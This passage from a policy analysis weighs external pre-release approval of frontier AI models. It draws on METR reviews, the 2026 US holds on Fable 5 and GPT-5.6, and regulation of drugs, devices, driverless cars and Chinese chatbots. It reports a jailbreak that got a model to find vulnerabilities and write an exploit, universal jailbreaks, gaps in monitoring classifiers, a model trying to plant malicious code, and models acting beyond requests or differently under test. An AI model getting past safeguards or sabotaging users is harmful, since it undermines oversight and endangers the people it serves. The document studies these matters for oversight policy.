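| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Mythos 5, with partners since June; Model 2, in internal use | Agreed it was low | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| METR, November 2026 | The same two models | Agreed it was low | Warning threshold plausibly already crossed |

The last two columns support different conclusions, so the effect of a veto would have depended on the question put to the approver. If the law had let METR stop only models it considered too dangerous, METR would, judging by its verdicts, have stopped none of Anthropic's models. If the law had required Anthropic to convince METR that its models were safe, Opus 4.6 might well have failed at first. METR writes that, without the evidence from after the release, it would probably have asked for much more information and might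 have classed some of its objections as critical.

Anthropic could probably have met part of that demand. It gave METR an analysis of how its staff used the model, other test results, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough to show that the risk was very low. A refusal might have forced the company to make a better case and run better tests. It would also have delayed a model that METR later judged to carry very little risk. On what is now known, the delay would have been unnecessary, even though the approver would have been right to find the original evidence inadequate.

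A pre-release approver would face this problem regularly, because some of the best evidence about a model comes from using it. Releasing a model in stages could provide a little of that evidence early, but it would expose some users before the approver is satisfied. It would work best for dangers that appear quickly in ordinary use, and badly for a flaw like the one in the January incident, which went unnoticed in Anthropic's own transcripts until someone had another reason to collect them.

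METR would also have found it difficult to meet a deadline. Its March review took three weeks, its May review more than seven, and its 2025 review more than nine. Only the March review would have fit within the 30 days allowed by the US government's voluntary process. METR had no statutory deadline, so it might have been able to work faster. But the March review, the quickest of the three, also repeated the error in the staff survey, which METR discovered only when it returned to the subject.

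Outside reviewers prompted these corrections without needing a veto. In 2025 Anthropic re-examined its training because METR had asked about it. In 2026 it disclosed the missing survey answer in correspondence, and it found the overlooked transcripts while preparing to share material. Each time, Anthropic had to go back to its own records because an outsider wanted to see them. A legal duty to answer an assessor's questions could have the same effect at companies that would never invite an assessor in, while leaving the final decision to the developer.

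A veto might even have made these corrections less likely. Anthropic lost little by admitting that its first answer about training was wrong, since the models were already on sale. A company waiting for permission to launch would have had a reason to check its answers less carefully. Penalties for false statements would counter that incentive, but they work best against lies and do less about a company that sincerely believes its first answer and never checks it.

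All six reviews also depended on the developer's cooperation, or at least on its decision to publish. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the March, May and October 2026 reviews. It blocked none of them, and in the spring it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had failed to appear. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company committed only to "work towards a practice of" seeking such reviews.

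Five of the six reviews cover a single company, which scored highest of the twelve in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of safety frameworks. There is less evidence from other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but they too had chosen to take part. METR's method also relied heavily on truthful answers, which a less willing developer might not give.

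The record also contains no case of a developer deploying a model against one of these reviewers' advice. In most of the reviews, the model was already on the market, so there was no launch to advise on. The evidence for outside scrutiny is therefore fairly good, but there is almost none for a power to block deployments. The reviews can't show whether developers would have heeded a warning.

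## The US government's holds on Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted three AI models that their developers wanted on the market. It took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use three days after their release, and it had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies before a general launch. No law required either company to get approval, but for several weeks both had to act as if one did. The two holds are the closest thing so far to a trial of external approval for frontier models.

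### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a government directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. The order therefore restricted some internal use, which a rule about public release would not have covered. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

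The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. DW reports that US officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, could exploit flaws that such models find. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that the company at first received only verbal evidence. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic.

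Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws, which security staff do every day, and called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit, which the June 12 statement hadn't mentioned.

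If those tests are right, cutting off foreign users didn't keep this capability from a foreign government, which could have used Kimi. Castro's argument about rival models therefore has some force here. But the tests cover only the examples in Amazon's report. The government may have worried that the same technique would extract harder vulnerabilities that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and the government hasn't published any evidence that it did.

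On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which MeriTalk describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

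OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release but didn't expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy then asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

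The limited release began on June 26, and the general release followed on July 9. The hold covered all three versions of the model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Sol was the most capable, and the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, did not advance the frontier.

Accounts differ on how much authority the government exercised. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's public announcement, states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI later said it had received a green light for the general release, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Trump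 administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The official's description may be legally accurate, since the June 2 executive order rules out mandatory preclearance and OpenAI described what it received as a request. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with a system in which nobody grants permission.

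### What changed in Fable 5

Anthropic protects Fable 5 partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. They block clearly harmful work, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous work, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some probably harmless requests as a wide safety margin, which makes it less likely that something dangerous gets through. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin.

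Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so some of that work now goes to the weaker model.

Anthropic measured the 99% figure itself, and only for a single technique. The figure doesn't show how much harder an attack became. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit that Amazon got from Fable 5. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which can do the same job unless its own safeguards refuse. The classifier could still have made Fable 5 safer by stopping people from using the technique on targets beyond Opus 4.8's ability. Measuring that would require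 trying the technique on such targets with both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic's announcement contains no such comparison.

Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agree that both the old and new ones are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's paraphrase is accurate, CAISI's endorsement is a reason to think Fable 5 was well protected before the order, but it doesn't show that the order improved anything.

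The Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat intelligence before publication, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments could make future releases safer, especially if testers get long enough to attack the safeguards before launch, but they did little to make Fable 5 itself safer. Some also extend work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so they can't all be attributed to the order.

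Anthropic might well have fixed the jailbreak without an order. It was already keeping customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and Amazon, one of its security partners, could have reported the problem directly. But the company considered the behaviour close to harmless, so without an order it might have moved more slowly or decided that the fix wasn't worth blocking more ordinary coding requests. It could have trained the classifier while the model stayed on the market. The order's only clear protective effect was that hardly anybody could use the model for 19 days, which kept anyone outside Anthropic from using the jailbreak.

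### What changed in GPT-5.6

On the day of the general release, Altman told CNBC (2026) that government testers had found problems in GPT-5.6. He said OpenAI fixed some, argued that others were good behaviour, and made "many changes" in the process, but he didn't name any of them. Altman had an interest in reassuring customers and staying on good terms with officials before his next launch, so his account is weak evidence of how much the changes mattered.

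OpenAI published safety results at the start of the hold, in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, and at the end, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. The two sets of results allow a rough comparison.

| Measurement | June 26 | July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk cybersecurity examples that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| The same, counting only users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
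| The same, counting only the model's output | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| High-risk biology examples that the monitoring system caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Success rate of OpenAI's best automated jailbreak after fixes | 0% | 0% |

None of these figures shows a clear improvement during the hold. The monitoring system still missed about a fifth of the cybersecurity examples in a test that OpenAI had made deliberately hard. OpenAI made one large measured gain, cutting the success rate of its best automated jailbreak from 10% to zero, but it had done so by June 26. Officials had been previewing the model for weeks by then and may have prompted some of the earlier work, which this comparison would not capture.

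In July OpenAI also reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. OpenAI hadn't listed this more cautious approach among the main points of its June card, so it may have adopted the approach during the hold. But the figure compares Sol with older models, not with the version that partners received in June. It also counts activity that is only potentially harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

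The most informative outside results came from the UK AI Security Institute, which had no power over the launch. In every round of testing, often within hours, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are attacks that work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. The institute had advantages that a real attacker would lack, including access to the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and to the monitor's reasoning. But it found jailbreaks that still worked after OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for them automatically. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch, although the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones.

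This is good evidence that outside testing catches what a developer misses. The evidence that the hold helped is weaker, but it may have done so by giving testers more time. Four private testing organisations got access on June 3 and worked for more than a month, so a general release on June 26 would have come before they finished. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch. It doesn't date the fixes, and we can't tell how many it would otherwise have made after release.

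The government's two decisions are also hard to reconcile. It stopped Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak when, according to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal one. Yet it let GPT-5.6 go ahead even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more. There may have been a good reason for the difference. OpenAI had worked to fix the weaknesses it knew about, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which would make a gap in Fable 5's filters more dangerous. But the government hasn't explained either decision, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the same standard to both.

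Judging by company and press reports, both reviews also seem to have concentrated on cybersecurity misuse. In July, after the government had cleared Mythos 5, the UK institute ran the test in which that model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The danger was a model breaking rules on its own initiative, which a better jailbreak filter on Fable 5 would not have prevented. GPT-5.6 had a milder problem of the same kind. OpenAI reported in both June and July that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it still rarely did so.

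### The costs and the objections

Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Those users kept access to its older models, but organisations using Mythos 5 to secure their software lost it for at least two weeks, which harmed safety as well as business. OpenAI made the same complaint about the hold on GPT-5.6, saying it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders" and others and shouldn't become the long-term default.

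Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked having the government "picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Someone has to choose who goes first in a staged release, and a government may know which organisations run critical systems. But early access to a better model is commercially valuable, and officials who grant it without public criteria can favour friends or punish critics. They could limit this risk by publishing eligibility rules and letting the developer apply them.

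Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July that the White House may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice while denying it. He dislikes the FDA's approach because he expects any agency with that power to become politicised, but he thinks the AI process is worse in some respects. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a procedure Congress set up, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence the public learned of through the press. He adds that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

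Londoño's complaint about missing reasons is well supported. He goes beyond the evidence when he writes that the Fable 5 case shows companies will probably face retaliation if they don't submit to the supposedly voluntary tests. Anthropic did submit. By its account, the US government and others tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. The case instead suggests that going through a voluntary review gave the company no protection when officials changed their minds three days later. Londoño also writes that nobody has any recourse against such decisions. That may be too strong, since SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that an unnamed company that lost access is suing over the order.

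Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block model releases, but it complained that the June order was not transparent, fair or grounded in technical facts. It also warned that a rule blocking any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release, because no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks.

### Why the summer is an imperfect test

The Fable 5 order was a recall. Under a formal approval rule, an approver would have had to decide before June 9, when Amazon's finding was not yet available, and the government's own testers had already seen the model without stopping it. We therefore can't assume that the approver would have caught the jailbreak. Recalling a model is also more disruptive than delaying it, because people have begun to depend on it, so the disruption over those 19 days probably overstates what an equal delay before launch would cause.

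Export law was also a poor tool for the job. It let the government restrict who could use the models by nationality, but the complaint was about a safeguard that failed for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warns that developers and their customers may now need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would not make a model harder to jailbreak. An approver with more options could have required a fix by a certain date, or suspended only cybersecurity work and left the rest of Fable 5 running.

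The GPT-5.6 hold came before general release, so it resembles approval more closely. But the government published neither a standard for passing nor a deadline, and nobody knows whether it would have blocked the launch if OpenAI had refused to make changes.

Neither hold could show whether developers test more thoroughly in advance when they know the standard they must meet. In the theory of drug approval, much of the benefit comes from that extra testing. Anthropic is now drafting a possible standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since it needed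 little more than a request to fix some code and Anthropic has described it in public. The scale would not have settled June's dispute unless it also specified how to weigh the four scores and what total justifies taking a model off the market.

For now, companies learn what the government wants by negotiating with it. Altman expects OpenAI's next review to go more smoothly because the company now understands the process. A developer that hasn't been through a review has no comparable way to prepare.

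## Safety results where products already need approval

Makers of medicines and medical devices have needed outside approval for decades, and driverless-car companies in California and chatbot providers in China now need it too. Some of these fields have years of records on what happened to products after approval. The records are hard to interpret because hardly anyone sells a product without approval where the law requires it, so researchers seldom have a comparison group that went through internal review alone. Instead, they compare countries, approval routes, or different approved products.

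### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954. It became popular as a sedative with supposedly no side effects, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960, Grünenthal's American licensee, Merrell, asked the FDA for permission to sell it. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies. The United States, where the drug never went on general sale, had 17 cases.

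American law already required a company to prove that a drug was safe before marketing it, as the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013). Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled Merrell's application for thalidomide, had been at the agency for a month. Merrell pressed her to approve the drug, but she didn't. According to The Independent, a German newspaper reported a link between thalidomide and deformities in children in November 1961, and the drug was off the German market within ten days. By then Merrell had been waiting 14 months for American approval.

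A rough estimate is that the refusal prevented about 2,000 injuries. The United States had a little over three times as many people as West Germany, so injuries at the German rate would have come to about 8,000. But thalidomide was on sale in Germany for about four years, while an American launch in late 1960 would have had only a year before news of the injuries broke, which cuts the estimate to a quarter of that. American doctors might have prescribed the drug much more or much less than this assumes. Still, the estimate fits the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, an official history that credits her with saving perhaps thousands of people from death or lifelong disability.

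Kelsey could hold thalidomide back because Merrell had to prove it safe and, in her judgment, hadn't done so. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she didn't know about the birth defects in Europe when she first reviewed the application. If the FDA had needed to prove the drug dangerous, Merrell could have been selling it while the proof was still accumulating in Germany.

She also had experience that helped her question the company's case. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* explains that her malaria drug research had shown her that a mother and her unborn baby can react differently to the same drug. Work for a medical journal had taught her which doctors kept putting their names to weak articles. That background made her less likely to share Merrell's blind spots than a reviewer with the same training as the company's staff.

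Thalidomide is famous because the FDA's refusal to approve it turned out to be right, but we can't infer from one case how often the FDA stops harmful drugs or how many good ones it delays. The evidence that proved Kelsey right came from patients abroad, who had no such protection. The refusal also didn't protect everyone in the United States, since some of the American mothers had received the drug from doctors who were trying it out for Merrell.

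### Devices approved first in Europe or first in the United States

In a 2016 study in *The BMJ*, Hwang and colleagues examined safety alerts and recalls for 309 medical devices. Of the 232 approved first in the EU, 62 (27%) later had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences, they found that devices approved first in the EU had alerts or recalls at 2.9 times the rate of the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

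In the EU at the time, a company could market a device if it performed "as intended" and was likely to be safe, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). For high-risk devices, the FDA also required evidence that they worked for patients. The result suggests that a more demanding approver lets fewer faulty products through. It can't show how much external approval adds to internal review, because high-risk devices needed external approval in both the EU and the US.

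Companies also chose where to apply first. Those with thin evidence had reason to start in Europe, so the European group may have contained weaker devices even before review. If so, the FDA's reviewers caught fewer faults than the comparison suggests. The American rules could still explain some of the difference. In Carpenter and Ting's model, companies with weak products test more or stay away when they expect a refusal, and companies that went to Europe first may have been staying away from the FDA for that reason.

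The number of alerts and recalls also depends on how diligently people report problems. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review from 2012, describes Heneghan and colleagues' study of British recalls. Manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are very unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise probably came from a change in reporting. Heneghan and colleagues also asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details, including the clinical data behind the approval, but only four makers supplied them.

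Death counts are no more reliable. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation* gives 184 reported deaths linked to devices in Germany from 2005 to 2015, or about 17 a year. An Australian estimate suggests that about 0.5% of adverse device events are officially reported. At that rate, Germany would have had more than 3,000 deaths a year, though this is probably too high because deaths are reported more often than lesser harms. The range is too wide to convert Hwang and colleagues' recalls into lives saved.

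Comparisons within the United States are also inconclusive. The FDA has a demanding route called premarket approval and an easier one called 510(k) clearance. If stricter review prevents faults, we might expect fewer recalls of devices that went through premarket approval. Some studies collected in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found fewer recalls of these devices, and others found more. The FDA sends the riskiest devices through premarket approval, so they could have more recalls even if the review works well.

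### AI devices that resemble older ones

A company using the 510(k) route has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but the FDA doesn't require it to run a prospective trial on people. Nearly all AI medical devices reach the American market this way, and most of them help radiologists read scans. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of such comparisons, since the older device may never have had a rigorous trial itself.

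*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 109 of those were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty.

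The figure for early recalls probably overstates the problem. The count ended in November 2024, too soon for a device cleared in 2023 to have had a late recall, so a list with many new products will contain a high share of early recalls. About 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Large companies also tend to sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

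A later study makes the link with clinical testing look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

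The raw recall rates of devices with and without a study differ threefold. Ren and colleagues estimated the first-year risk of recall for an otherwise typical device with no reported problems at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. The kind of product mattered more, as 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Much of the threefold difference may therefore come from the kind of device rather than from how well companies had tested it.

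Neither study includes devices that the FDA turned down or that companies sold without clearance, so neither can show how much harm the FDA's review prevented. They do show that a regulator can approve hundreds of AI products on little clinical evidence. A law on frontier models could have the same result if it let developers clear a new model by showing that it resembled an approved one. The EU's code of practice already waives independent evaluation for some models on similar grounds. Lee and colleagues suggest making a clearance lapse after a fixed time unless the company supplies data to confirm it, which would also suit AI models.

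### Driverless cars in California

A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars commercially in the state. It also needs authorisation from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in them. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had both.

In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC found that Cruise had met the requirements and submitted a complete passenger safety plan, and on August 10, 2023, it allowed the company to expand its service. Critics objected that the commission knew driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times, yet set no conditions to prevent more incidents. Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged in a CPUC statement that there wasn't yet the data to judge driverless cars against human drivers. Later that month, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV halved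 the company's permitted fleet of 300 cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

On October 2, less than eight weeks after the expansion, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software had misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, dragging her about 20 feet.

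Neither agency had found this flaw, and a better permit review probably wouldn't have either, because the flaw appeared only after an unlikely sequence of events that might never occur in a test programme. It is more reasonable to criticise the approvals over the incidents with first responders, which officials knew about when they let the service grow.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among its reasons that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

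Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the second charge. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed the DMV on October 3. Cruise employees planned to play a video of the accident and let officials ask questions. A poor internet connection probably kept the DMV from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon, city officials watched the same video without interruption, noticed that the car had moved again, and asked about it.

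Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead. But it was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators. Cruise also had a reason to avoid awkward questions, because the DMV had yet to consider its plan to enlarge its fleet. A frontier developer with a launch pending would have much the same reason.

The suspension kept driverless Cruise cars off California's roads until the company could explain the cause, show that it had tested a fix and account for the information it had left out. Within days Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 driving systems to replace the software. Federal investigators had also opened an inquiry on October 16, so these steps can't be credited to the DMV alone. For 22 days after the accident, Cruise's permits remained in force and its software still had the flaw. The DMV could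 have stopped the cars on the first day if it had known the full details of the accident.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. A company must now submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas to the DMV, which evaluates it and may consult outside experts. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary self-assessments that federal regulators have long invited without ruling or commenting on them. The DMV must find that a system poses no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit, but the rules don't define the term, which leaves the DMV a great deal of discretion.

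The rules also require testing in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles at each stage before commercial use, and a heavy truck 500,000. These distances are too short to measure the rate of rare accidents well. If a car drives 100,000 miles without a particular kind of accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that such accidents happen less than about once in 33,000 miles. American traffic kills roughly one person per 80 million miles. The DMV treats these distances as minimums and says it won't rely on them alone, so the quality of the safety case matters more.

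Other changes address what went wrong after the Cruise accident. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now limit a fleet's size, speed, area or operating weather when safety requires it, without fully suspending the fleet. It can also demand details of an incident. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the draft rules, describes reply deadlines of 24 hours for events such as a serious injury and ten business days for fuller requests. If those duties had existed in 2023, Cruise would have found it harder to wait for officials to ask the right question.

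A company must get its permit modified before making certain changes. The draft lists changes such as higher speeds, new areas and new vehicle models, but not new driving software alone, although Cruise's flaw was in its software. Applicants give their software version on the application form so that the department can track risks from one version to the next. California therefore depends partly on monitoring after approval to catch a bad update, as an AI regulator would if it didn't review every change to a model. It is too early to tell whether the new rules prevent accidents, and they may not last in this form, since the California Teamsters have promised to challenge them in court.

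### Chatbots in China

China comes closest to requiring external approval for general-purpose AI. Any public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that a company needs a full filing if it developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed the model. A company whose app directly uses an already filed model needs only a simpler registration.

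The system grew out of a much lighter 2022 rule, which let providers of recommendation algorithms launch a service first and required them to submit their details to the government within ten working days. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* traces how officials adapted this registry for language models, and describes the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing". A developer can therefore read the published standard and still not know exactly what officials will ask for.

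The provider carries out the safety assessment and submits the report with its filing, as the technical document translated in ETO's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* sets out. A national standard on the same subject followed in April 2025. The compliance company Tech Jacks Solutions lists what a provider has to prepare:

- at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk
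- at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse, and another 500 that it should answer
- a filter list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly

A model can also fail by refusing too many legitimate questions. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 that testers sample, or 5%. This limit discourages developers from passing the safety test by making the model useless, and American and European proposals have nothing like it.

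Most of these requirements concern what a chatbot may tell people. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes the rules on training data as "focused on content control". Developers must filter the data in several stages for 11 types of illegal and nine types of "unhealthy" information, though they must also protect personal data and intellectual property. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the earlier document, notes that the document's guidance on questions about China's political system and history is specific to a tightly censored internet.

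The earlier document also covers safety in the wider sense, with instructions for providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to assess the security of their hardware and software supply chains. A bank of prompts can also test whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, but it reveals little about what an AI agent would do over hours of work with access to tools. The most serious incidents at American companies arose from agents working in this way. A service could pass the Chinese tests without anyone having checked for that danger.

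Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 48 new services completed filing and 46 applications or functions completed registration in China in January and February 2026. Those figures suggest that a government can process many AI products when providers do the testing and the tests are standardised. They leave out services whose providers gave up or are still waiting, and they can't show whether the process prevented any accidents or misuse. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given the fierce competition and rapid releases among Chinese developers.

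### What carries over to frontier models

The thalidomide case is a good argument for making developers prove that their models are safe. Kelsey could refuse the drug without knowing what was wrong with it. A frontier model may have a fault that neither the developer nor the approver has thought of, and an approver that can refuse a model when the evidence is weak has some protection against it. However, waiting helped in 1961 because people elsewhere were already taking the drug. If a developer holds a model back everywhere, the only new evidence comes from further tests and internal use, so an approver would need the records of that use. If another country gets the model first, its residents bear the risk, as German families did with thalidomide.

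Evidence from drug trials transfers less well to AI. The pill sold in pharmacies is the same one tested in the trial, and it works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. AI developers, however, change their models after release, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Software updates can also change how an approved driverless car drives. Different behaviour during tests is less of a problem for these cars, because test drives take place on the same roads as paid trips.

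Device regulators can also learn from failure more safely than an AI approver could. Hwang and colleagues could detect a difference between two approval systems because they had 309 devices to compare and dozens of recalls, and most single faults in a device harm few people. Only a handful of frontier models are released each year, and a single failure of one could be catastrophic. California could wait for a terrible accident before suspending Cruise, but an AI regulator's main task is to prevent even the first catastrophe.

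Near misses would be more useful to an AI approver if it learned of them. The DMV had the authority to act on October 3 but acted three weeks later, after another agency told it what Cruise had not disclosed. An AI law could require developers to report incidents in full and hand over the raw logs, and penalize them for omitting facts they know to be important. This requirement would help whether or not the law also required approval before release.

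The power to suspend also works well for AI models that a company runs on its own computers. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order, just as Cruise could park its cars. California's newer option of limiting a fleet also has equivalents for AI, such as capping the number of users or switching off a model's access to certain tools. Neither suspension nor these limits work for models with published weights.

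A legal requirement for approval makes companies meet the approver's standard, but it reduces accidents only as far as that standard covers the ways accidents happen. Developers in China have to build question banks and keyword filters because the state cares about what chatbots say, and that work does little to reveal whether a model would sabotage its users. The American reviews of June 2026 had a similar gap, as they apparently focused on cybersecurity misuse.

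## The competence, access and independence of the approving body

An approval rule gives an outside body the final decision on a release, whether or not that body can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. An approver that can't may be worse than none, because it still delays releases and its approval reassures customers and officials who might otherwise have stayed cautious.

### What drug regulators can take for granted

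Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for medicines because the FDA can identify the product, measure its risks, see what tests the company runs, and stop anyone from selling it without permission. In 2024 they concluded that frontier AI might not meet these conditions yet but could later. Two years on, it is much closer to meeting some of them than others.
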